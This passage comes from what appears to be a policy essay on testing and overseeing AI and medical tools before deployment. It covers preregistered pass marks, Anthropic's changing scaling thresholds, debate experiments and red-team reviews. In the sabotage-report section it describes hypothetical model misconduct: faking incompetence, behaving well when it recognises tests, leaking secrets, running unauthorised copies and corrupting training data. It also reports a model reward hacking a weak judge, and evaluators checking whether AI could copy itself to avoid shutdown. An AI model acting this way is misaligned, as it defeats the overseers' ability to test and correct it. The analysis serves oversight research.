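| Pass marks | Treatment within an hour is at least 4 percentage points more common with the tool, and the data rule out, with 95% confidence, a rise of more than 2 points in waits over two hours |
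| Analysis | An outside statistician counts every patient by week of arrival, whether or not staff followed the tool's advice, and reports borderline deaths both ways |
| Stopping rule | An independent doctor looks for harm after six months and may end the trial. Nobody ends it early because the results look good |
| If the tool fails | The network switches it off, the vendor publishes all the results, and the vendor can reapply only with a new trial |

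The 4-point mark is based on how much the results could vary by chance. If the departments see 4,000 of these seriously ill patients a year, about 2,000 will arrive in each kind of week. Suppose 60% of them start treatment within an hour whichever system is in use. Chance will typically move the difference between the two groups by about 1.5 points, and a useless tool will reach 4 points only about 0.5% of the time. The real probability of reaching 4 points by chance would be somewhat higher, because patients who arrive in the same busy week affect one another's waits.

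There is no pass mark for deaths, because one year of data from one network is too little to detect a net gain of 30 lives. If the registration states this in advance, neither the vendor nor opponents can present a chance change in deaths as proof that the tool works or that it kills people.

The stopping rule prevents a less obvious kind of selection. A vendor that checks its results five times during a trial, and stops as soon as they look favourable, raises its false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%. The last row matters just as much. If the network hasn't decided what will happen after a failure, the vendor can argue that the tool narrowly missed, that staff were still learning and that the next version will be better. These claims may be true, but the vendor would have had no reason to make them if the tool had passed.

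### What happened when researchers registered their trials

The best-known evidence for registration comes from heart disease trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The US trial registry opened in 2000, and the researchers who ran the later trials had to name their main outcome in advance.

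This comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. The later trials tested different treatments, and ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have presented about half of the later trials as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

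Psychologists have found a similar gap between ordinary papers and registered reports, for which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

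The two groups may have differed in other ways. Researchers might choose a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, and 41 of the 71 registered reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies. Among the other 30, the success rate was still 50%, so the repeat studies don't explain the gap. Journals also can't reject a registered report for disappointing results, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fixing the plan from the effect of guaranteed publication.

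Registering outcomes in advance does little if nobody compares the published results with the register. In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against what the researchers had said they would measure. On average, the researchers correctly reported 76% of their main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes per trial without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. Some editors objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, which may excuse some of the researchers but is also a reason to write better entries.

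An overseer has more power than a reader of medical journals. The hospital network can compare the vendor's report with the registration line by line and refuse the tool if the report leaves out a registered outcome.

### A pass mark that makes bluffing unprofitable

A vendor that knows its tool is useless may still pay for a trial, hoping for a lucky result. *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (Tetenov, 2016) and *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) show how an overseer can choose a pass mark that removes this incentive.

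Let *C* be the cost of the trial to the vendor, *R* the vendor's reward if the network approves the tool, and *α* the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a useless tool passes. A vendor with a useless tool can expect to make

*αR − C*

It will lose money on average if

*α < C / R*

If the trial costs $1 million and approval is worth $50 million, the false-positive rate has to be below 2% to make testing a useless tool unprofitable on average. At the conventional rate of 5%, a vendor that knows its tool is useless can expect to make $1.5 million by testing it anyway. At 1%, it can expect to lose $500,000. A vendor whose tool works and has an 80% chance of passing can expect to make $39 million, so the stricter threshold won't discourage that vendor unless it greatly reduces the tool's chance of passing.

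The rule still works if the vendor must pay for a complete new trial each time it tries again, because every attempt loses money on average. But measuring extra outcomes within one trial costs almost nothing. If the vendor could pick the best of five independent outcomes, a useless tool would pass 23% of the time, as with the five pilots earlier, and bluffing would earn an expected profit of about $10 million. The pass mark therefore has to apply to the whole trial, and the network can calculate it only if the vendor has registered every outcome that could count as a success.

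The network could also require a deposit that the vendor would lose if the tool failed. A deposit of about $1.6 million would make bluffing unprofitable even at a 5% false-positive rate. This would help when the network has too few patients for a stricter pass mark, though a small company with a good tool might struggle to pay.

The calculation depends on *R*, which the vendor knows better than the network does and will want to understate. The rule also deters only vendors who know their tools are useless. A vendor who thinks its tool has a 30% chance of working will still run the trial, and should. The formula also ignores the harm a bad product could do, so a dangerous product may need a stricter threshold than *C*/*R*, as Rudner's argument implies.

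For the largest AI systems, the ratio of testing costs to earnings would be very small. If a developer spends $10 million on safety tests for a model that will earn it $10 billion, the tests would have to pass an unsafe model less than 0.1% of the time. A developer can't credibly claim such a low error rate for a staff survey or a handful of expert opinions.

### Anthropic's preset thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was once the most prominent attempt by an AI company to fix its criteria in advance. The first version, from September 2023, listed levels of ability that would make a model dangerous and the protections each would require. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if the protections weren't ready in time, and that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

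Under the version in force from May 2025, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold or act as though the model had crossed it. If it then couldn't provide the required protections, or equally good temporary ones, it would replace the model with a weaker one and, if the weights weren't secure, delete them. It would also pause training of any equally capable model. The company expected these steps to be rarely necessary.

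Under this rule, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. The company hadn't shown that the model was dangerous, and it might have done nothing under a policy that required proof of danger.

But in October 2024, Anthropic had already replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed so often that asking the board to approve them beforehand was impractical. In the terms of the hospital's registration, the company still fixed the pass mark and the consequences of failure in advance, but chose the measurement later.

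Anthropic's policy set one threshold at a model's ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold, but that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the policy would have required a similar analysis only above the threshold.

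Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped both that threshold and the promise to pause. The new version replaced lists of required protections with a recommendation that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic said AI was developing too quickly for it to specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which protections would be enough. It acknowledged that developers might disagree about what counts as a good argument.

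### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

One threshold remained throughout the rewriting, though its form changed. It marks the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, so that other dangers could emerge faster than anyone can prepare for them.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic would do on reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Observed or projected progress in one year equal to two average years from 2018 to 2024 | At a minimum, secure its models against theft by states. It also expected to have to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels |
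| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, monitor its own AI development closely, test its models' alignment and publish Risk Reports with outside review |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Observed or expected progress at double the rate without much help from AI, plausibly due in large part to automation. Alternatively, models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at competitive cost | The same plans as in February |

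The oldest wording was the easiest to check. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method. It estimated annual growth of 4.2-fold from computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after the main training, which multiply to about 35-fold. Two years of growth in one year would therefore be 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which the company rounded to about 1,000. The third factor was an informal estimate, but an outsider could at least dispute it.

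Readers of version 3.0 couldn't tell whether AI had to double the rate of progress or only researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate of progress, which is harder to double.

The July wording also changed the baseline. Progress now had to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it had seen over at least three generations of models. The company didn't give a figure for either rate. If growth averaged 35-fold a year but reached 50-fold a year over the fastest such period, the requirement would rise from 1,225-fold to 2,500-fold a year.

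At the same time, Anthropic decided how to treat a case in which progress from human effort halves because the easy ideas have run out, and AI then doubles the total, leaving the overall pace unchanged. This wouldn't count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue steadily instead of accelerating. That rule makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how much of the research humans still do.

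The new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the date on which, METR later judged, the company's models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic's private estimate was so close to a factor of two that small changes in the definition could have determined whether the threshold was met. Outsiders have good reason to be suspicious of a change made at such a time. But the July wording, like the 2025 wording, also counted expected progress, which made the threshold easier to reach. Four months later, Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold, which would be surprising if it had rewritten the definition to avoid doing so.

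On 2 November, in an update to its share prospectus, Anthropic said that it might soon meet the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research and development. The company was still assessing the data and hadn't found that any current model exceeded the threshold, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. Three days later, METR published its own estimate of the acceleration.

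On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

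Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed much stronger security before training or deploying a model that crossed this line. Under the July policy, crossing it doesn't automatically stop anything. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. That commitment doesn't apply if Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It must also get an outside review if a Risk Report covers such a model and the public version omits important information. According to 杨, the company said in its November filing that it had no plans to let Claude design its successors without substantial human oversight, and that it was considering another change to the policy to preserve human control.

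### The company's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for the February rewrite was that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, report a second argument, that the thresholds gave the company an incentive not to admit when a model had crossed one, because crossing could force it to adopt very expensive protections or pause. This incentive could have distorted the company's picture of the risk.

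The blogger thezvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that only has to convince itself can always find a strong enough argument for a release that matters to it. He objected that the new policy contains no check that a model must pass before release. He thought the old levels were meant to make Anthropic keep its word when that became hard, or at least admit that it hadn't. He also thought the company had broken promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

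How firm those promises were is open to dispute. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. It said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment was always conditional, but that Anthropic let people believe it was binding.

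Williams and Freund viewed the change more favorably as they studied it. They had worried that dropping the pause would make an unsafe release more likely and encourage other companies to weaken their frameworks. But they came to prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would probably break, and they valued the new Risk Reports. They still complained that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

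That complaint also answers the company's argument about incentives. A student who marks her own exam will be tempted to mark generously if failing means expulsion. The school can lower the penalty or have someone else mark the exam. Anthropic reduced the consequences of failing, which probably does make its reports more candid, as its November declaration suggests. But a candid report that changes nothing is less useful than a threshold with consequences that someone outside the company applies. A government is the obvious candidate, but Thezvi recognises that one with the power to block any model could use that power for other purposes.

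### Systems whose uses nobody can list

Unlike a triage tool, which has one job, a general-purpose model has thousands, many of which its developer doesn't know about, so nobody could write a table like the hospital's for all of them. New abilities may also appear during training, and a test that was difficult when the developer chose it may be too easy by the time the model is ready.

A developer doesn't have to predict every use, however, because it can register criteria for only the benefits it intends to count. If Anthropic wants to count faster science as a benefit, it can say in advance which scientists it will study, what they would otherwise use, and how much faster they would have to work for the benefit to count. It can leave any uses it didn't foresee for the next determination. The worst harms are also easier to list than the uses, and Anthropic's reports already list four threats.

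Success criteria can be fixed in advance for particular uses of AI. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues reported a pre-registered experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what was wrong and where to seek help. Some consulted one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever they normally would. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the people without them. A company free to choose its measure after seeing these results could have truthfully advertised the 95%. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

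Fixing a pass mark in advance is most valuable when the result is close. In the Swedish MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists used AI to help them read breast scans. The main outcome was the rate of cancers that came to light between screenings, many of which a scan might have caught. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with the usual two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that the rate was 12% lower with AI, but that the data were compatible with a rate up to 18% higher. The AI passed, but it would have failed with a limit of 15%. If the researchers had chosen 20% after seeing the data, readers would have had little reason to trust the result.

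Academic researchers ran both of these studies. AI companies rarely register tests of their own general-purpose models in this way, and some criteria would be risky to publish because they describe what a weapon-maker needs. A company can still fix such criteria in advance by giving a copy to someone else. In 2025, Anthropic kept a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that would trigger stronger protections, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes. A dated copy would let an institute confirm later that the company hadn't changed the list after testing its model.

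Some criteria will turn out to be wrong, and registering them doesn't rule out changing them. Medical researchers amend their plans during a trial, and readers can judge an amendment if it has a date and a reason. Anthropic already does much of this. It publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes and, usually, reasons. In October 2024, it also listed four ways it had departed from the policy in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed a set of tasks, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, and failed to design some tests with the required safety margin.

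That list is more candid than most of the medical papers in the COMPare project. But the company also decided that every departure posed minimal risk. It then relaxed two of the rules it had broken, by extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the fixed safety margin. Both decisions may have been right. A developer that changes a criterion could report its next result under both the old and new wording, so that outsiders can check whether the change affected the answer. For example, Anthropic's next Risk Report could state its rate of progress against both the 35-fold baseline of 2025 and the baseline of July 2026.

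## Giving someone the task of arguing against deployment

A registered test covers only the outcomes someone thought to register. Adversarial review can cover more because it gives a reviewer the task, means and incentive to find anything wrong with the deployer's case. The reviewer is deliberately biased, and economists have shown why a judge might want this.

### Why two partisans can beat one neutral investigator

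Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave the main argument in *Advocates* (1999). Suppose the hospital network is trying the triage tool in a small pilot. There may be evidence that the tool saves lives, evidence that it kills patients, or both. Anyone who spends $10,000 looking for either kind has a 50% chance of finding it. The network wants to extend the tool to every department if it sees only favourable evidence, remove it if it sees only unfavourable evidence, and leave the pilot as it is if it sees both or neither.

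The network first hires one neutral investigator. It can't observe how hard she works, so it pays her according to the decision. If it paid her well for leaving the pilot alone, she could collect the money without doing any work, so it pays a bonus only if her report leads to a change. She looks for favourable evidence and finds it half the time. She then stops, because she has earned her bonus and could only lose it by finding unfavourable evidence. In half of those cases, a quarter of the total, there is unfavourable evidence that nobody looked for.

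Now suppose the network hires two advocates. The one arguing for the tool gets nothing if the network removes it, $25,000 if the pilot continues and $50,000 if the network extends it. Her opponent gets the reverse. Whatever the other side finds, a discovery moves the decision one step in the finder's favour and adds $25,000 to the finder's pay. A 50% chance of that is worth $12,500, which is more than the search costs. Both advocates therefore search, and the network sees everything there is to find and always pays them a total of $50,000.

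The network could pay the neutral investigator for evidence instead of for decisions. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to such contracts and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts made a different argument in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), about evidence the parties already have. When only the vendor can speak, the network has to be suspicious of anything the vendor doesn't report. If an opponent has the same test results and wants the opposite decision, she will reveal whatever the vendor leaves out. Even a trusting network then learns the truth, as long as it can check what each side shows it.

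Opposition doesn't always make experts search harder for information, though. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit to paying by outcome. They find that without such payments, each expert may search less because the other is searching too, and a judge can even do better with a single biased expert. The network therefore can't assume that a critic has looked for evidence just because it invited her to the meeting.

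### Where advocacy fails

Having an advocate on each side doesn't help if neither has the crucial fact. For example, if the tool ranks patients too low when they speak little English, and no hospital recorded its patients' languages, the vendor and the critic can argue for weeks without discovering the problem.

Unequal resources are a more common difficulty. Suppose 30% of tools like this one have a serious hidden flaw. A critic with six months and full access would find it 90% of the time, so finding nothing would lower the probability of a flaw to 4%. A critic with one week might find it 20% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the probability only to 26%. In both cases, the vendor could truthfully advertise that an independent critic had found no serious flaw. The economist Hyun Song Shin showed in 1998 that a judge can partly correct for unequal knowledge by putting the burden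 of proof on the better-informed side, here the vendor.

The judge may also reward the better speaker. Milgrom and Roberts avoid this problem by assuming that the judge can verify the evidence, but a hospital board often has little besides the arguments on which to base its decision.

### Experiments with debaters

AI researchers have studied this problem because they expect that people will have to supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked people to judge which of two answers to a question about a science-fiction story was correct, without letting them read the story. Two AI debaters that had the story argued for different answers. In a comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the person judging asked questions.

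Two later experiments used subjects on which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. The table shows how often people were right before and after help, except that the 60% for Khan and colleagues comes from people who had no help at all:

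| Experiment | With one adviser | With two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | 60% → 78% | 60% → 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | 51% → 49% | 41% → 58% |

Debate beat a single adviser each time. The 2024 result is the most impressive, but in that experiment software marked which quotations came from the story, so the judges could check part of what they heard. The 58% in the 2026 experiment is a real improvement but not much better than chance.

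The results for single advisers should worry anyone who hears only from a deployer. In the COVID-19 experiment, when people began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Khan and colleagues also found that judges did worse as single advisers became more persuasive, but better as debaters became more persuasive. Persuasive arguments seem less likely to mislead people when someone argues the other side.

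How a panel reaches its decision may matter too. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes after a debate, giving more weight to more confident votes, the groups were right 65% of the time, up from 46%. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy. A hospital board could have its members vote privately before they talk.

AI judges have had mixed results. In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but cut that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave AI judges solutions to programming and logic problems, along with a critic that could agree or disagree with each solution. The critic improved judgements in three of five judge-critic pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped only when it was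 better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible for people too.

In the three successful pairings, the judges accepted 7–10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect. This suggests that one good written critique may give an overseer with little time most of the benefit.

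Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards rose while its answers got worse. With a critic, its accuracy stayed close to its peak. But in early runs the judge favoured long criticism, and the critic learned to win almost every time by writing more. Limiting the critic to 150 words solved this, but left too little room for some good arguments. Wagner's proposal to make companies condense what they send to regulators has the same purpose as this limit, and the experiment suggests that critics should have a limit too.

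### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The network could ask a board member to act as devil's advocate and argue against the tool whatever he really thinks, or it could find someone who sincerely opposes it. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared the two approaches in experiments they reported in 2001, in papers including *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*. A sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking than someone assigned to argue the same position. The role-players tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held, perhaps because people feel less need to answer an objection that nobody means. The researchers mostly measured the ideas people produced, which is weaker evidence than better decisions would be.

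Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found a partly similar pattern in AI models. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, they had models debate moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. The models won more often when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, but a separate AI model rated their arguments for the opposite side as clearer and more relevant. These questions had no right answers, so the study can't show whether judges are more likely to reach the truth when debaters argue for the side they favour. It also found a strong advantage for whoever spoke second, which is a good reason to have both sides submit their cases at the same time.

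The best critic of the triage tool might be a nurse who has already complained about it. But a sincere critic can be stubbornly wrong, and she may lose promotions for dissenting. If nobody on the staff objects, an assigned critic is better than none, especially if she has time to find her own evidence.

Some organisations keep a permanent team, often called a red team, to argue against proposed decisions. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Afghanistan in August 2021, the Defense Department concluded that a red team challenging the decision might have prevented the strike, according to *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*.

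### Attacking a safety argument claim by claim

Anthropic has a permanent team of this kind, called Alignment Stress-Testing. Two of its members, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review of the company's 2025 pilot report on sabotage, which METR also reviewed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) introduced the report and both reviews.

A reviewer can attack a written argument more easily if it consists of separate claims. Anthropic (2025) based much of the report on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

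| Claim | Main evidence | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work | Obvious errors in tests and everyday use | A single harmful act might not take that long |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks | Poor results on three tests of covert sabotage | Better prompting might have brought out more ability |
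| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next | An audit of its behaviour, and monitoring of its use | The model could have recognised unrealistic tests and behaved well |

Anthropic acknowledged the first two weaknesses itself. The third comes from *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post by an outside reader who admired the report. For each claim, Anthropic considered whether the model could have deceived its testers. On the first claim, it argued that because it had tried hard to train the model to be reliable, the model would have had to resist that training to fake incompetence.

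A critic who attacks one claim at a time can miss an assumption that all the claims share. Suppose each of three claims has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If half of each claim's risk comes from one shared cause, such as a model that can tell when it is being tested, that chance rises to about 5%.

The critic also has to check which conclusions depend on which claims. Anthropic examined nine routes from sabotage to catastrophe. The LessWrong reader thought the evidence was weakest for three of them, in which the model leaks the company's secrets, runs unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or corrupts the training data of later models. The case against all three relied heavily on the claim that the model had no lasting wish to do harm.

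Samuel Bowman, the report's lead author, said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team had all the information his team had. The internal team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the two reviews had led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and supported changes in how the company trained its models.

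They also wrote that they didn't accept every concern, and that more time and discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they chose to publish without waiting. Their announcement doesn't list the concerns they reject, so a reader has to compare three long documents to find out which points were still disputed when the discussion ended.

Insiders can all miss the same problem. According to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about whether training might have discouraged the model from revealing harmful reasoning, and this became clear only when METR asked about it. It therefore helps to have both internal and outside critics. In 2026 Anthropic repeated the internal review for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR read a draft of it (METR, 2026).

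The pilot is weak evidence of how an internal team would behave under pressure. Opus 4 was already on sale, and Anthropic's policy didn't yet require such a report, so a damning review would have embarrassed the company without stopping a release.

### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design a test that should settle their dispute. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, presents this as a remedy for scientific disputes that would otherwise stay unresolved. The vendor and the nurse who distrusts its tool could agree in advance on a trial that would change one of their minds, which would make the result hard for either to dismiss.

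The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and holding video calls in pairs. Each had to summarise the other side's views. They also proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates.

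| Median answer | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups barely converged, and some of the movement was unrelated to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

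Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. Events before 2030 don't explain much either. Learning whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down was one of the best cruxes, but it would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The groups differed more about the distant future, as the last row shows, and about what counts as a good argument. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave theoretical reasoning more weight and thought that more intelligent species had often driven others to extinction.

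Nobody has a record of forecasting events 77 years ahead, so the concerned group's failure to persuade good forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* is weaker evidence against the group's argument than one reader claimed. The study also can't show that debate is useless for everyone else, because it was small and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly.

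Scientists who try the method also rarely give up their theories. In a survey of participants, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Tests that both sides accept can also fail to address their main disagreement. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that looking for a test on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to a compromise about something peripheral. The vendor and the nurse might agree to measure how accurately the tool ranks patients, when they actually disagree about whether tired staff will stop thinking for themselves.

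A judge doesn't always need the two sides to agree about the risk, and even after their eight weeks of argument about it, the answer could still depend on the benefits. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill eight billion people, valued at $10 million each as before, for a loss of $80 quadrillion. If AI as a whole is worth $1 trillion a year, the risk outweighs the benefits when the probability of catastrophe is above 0.00125% a year. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% over 77 years is about 0.0016% a year, so both groups' estimates are above this break-even point. If AI is worth $10 trillion a year, the break-even point rises to 0.0125%, which is well above the sceptics' estimate but far below the concerned group's estimate of roughly 0.3% a year.

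### What a critic needs

The critic needs the same access as the vendor's own analysts, including to abandoned pilots and to the engineers who know why those pilots were stopped. She also needs enough time before the decision. The network could give her two months and tell readers of her report how long she had and what she couldn't examine, so that they can judge how much to trust the report if it finds no problems.

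The critic's pay shouldn't depend on whether the network approves the tool. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, advocates earn more when they win, but they can't forge evidence. A real critic who profits from refusal can exaggerate, for example by presenting a death the tool may have caused as one it certainly caused. A fixed fee removes that temptation but also some of the motive to search for problems. The network could add a bonus for each serious error that an independent expert confirms, much as Gujarat paid its auditors for accuracy.

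Finally, the board should answer her main objections in writing before it decides. It might accept an objection, reject it with a reason, or name the evidence that would settle it. This requires someone on the board to check each claim, which the AI judges failed to do in the pairings where criticism didn't help. A determined critic could delay the decision for years by raising new objections, so the board could limit her to her ten strongest.

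### An advocate for the benefits

If the only official advocate argues against deployment, the review adds to the pressure officials already feel to refuse. The vendor will argue for deployment, but its interest in selling the tool differs from patients' interest in surviving. It has little reason to mention a cheaper rival or a benefit it can't charge for. The board also has good reason to discount the vendor's claims, so patients who would gain from the tool may have no advocate the board believes.

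The network should therefore appoint a second person, independent of the vendor, to make the best honest case for those patients. She could estimate how many people will die during a delay and look for a version of the deployment that keeps most of the benefit. She would need the same access and terms as the critic, who should be free to challenge her figures.

The vendor, for example, may not propose the rule that lets nurses overrule the software, because the rule suggests that the software makes mistakes. A critic who wants the network to refuse the tool has no reason to improve it. An advocate for patients would propose the rule, since it would save more lives overall.

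## Checking the judgement after deployment

The hospital board can hear from both advocates and still decide wrongly, because a year's trial in one network can't answer every question about a tool. The board can limit the damage by approving the tool provisionally, for a limited time and on stated conditions, while someone collects the missing evidence.

### Designing a provisional approval

Suppose the triage tool has passed its registered trial on treatment times, but nobody knows yet whether it reduces deaths. The network could start with one department that receives 10,000 visits a year and check every month how long seriously ill patients wait. It could announce in advance that it will switch the tool off if the share of these patients waiting over two hours rises by more than 2 percentage points. The approval could also lapse after two years unless the vendor has produced good evidence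 about the tool's effect on deaths.

Starting in one department limits the harm. If the tool kills twice as many patients as the vendor claims, it will kill about 2 people a year in that department, compared with 20 across the network. But the network will learn a tenth as fast, so it should add departments as the evidence improves. It also needs data from other hospitals to measure the tool's effect on deaths. Thirty networks of this size would have about 30,000 emergency deaths a year. That total would typically vary by about 170 by chance, while a tool as good as the vendor claims would reduce it by 900.

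The expiry date makes the vendor responsible for acting, because it has to produce the evidence or lose the customer. If the approval continued until the board revoked it, the board would have to confront a vendor with sales to lose and staff who had got used to the software. The network also has to remain able to stop using the software. If its nurses never work without it, after two years they may be unable to, and the board will hesitate to switch it off whatever the data show.

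Anthropic's policy has some of these features. Each new Risk Report reviews the last one and must describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's protections differed from what the last report said. But Anthropic's determinations don't lapse if the evidence is late, and the executives who made those determinations also decide how to respond to bad news.

### Confirmatory trials that arrive late

Accelerated approval, the procedure the FDA used for Aduhelm, is provisional. Once the drug is on sale, the manufacturer must run a confirmatory trial to show that the early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, led to a real one. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed up all 166 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way up to 2022:

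| Status in August 2024 | Share of uses | Median time since accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 61% | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 18% | 3.8 years |
| Still provisional | 20% | Not reported |

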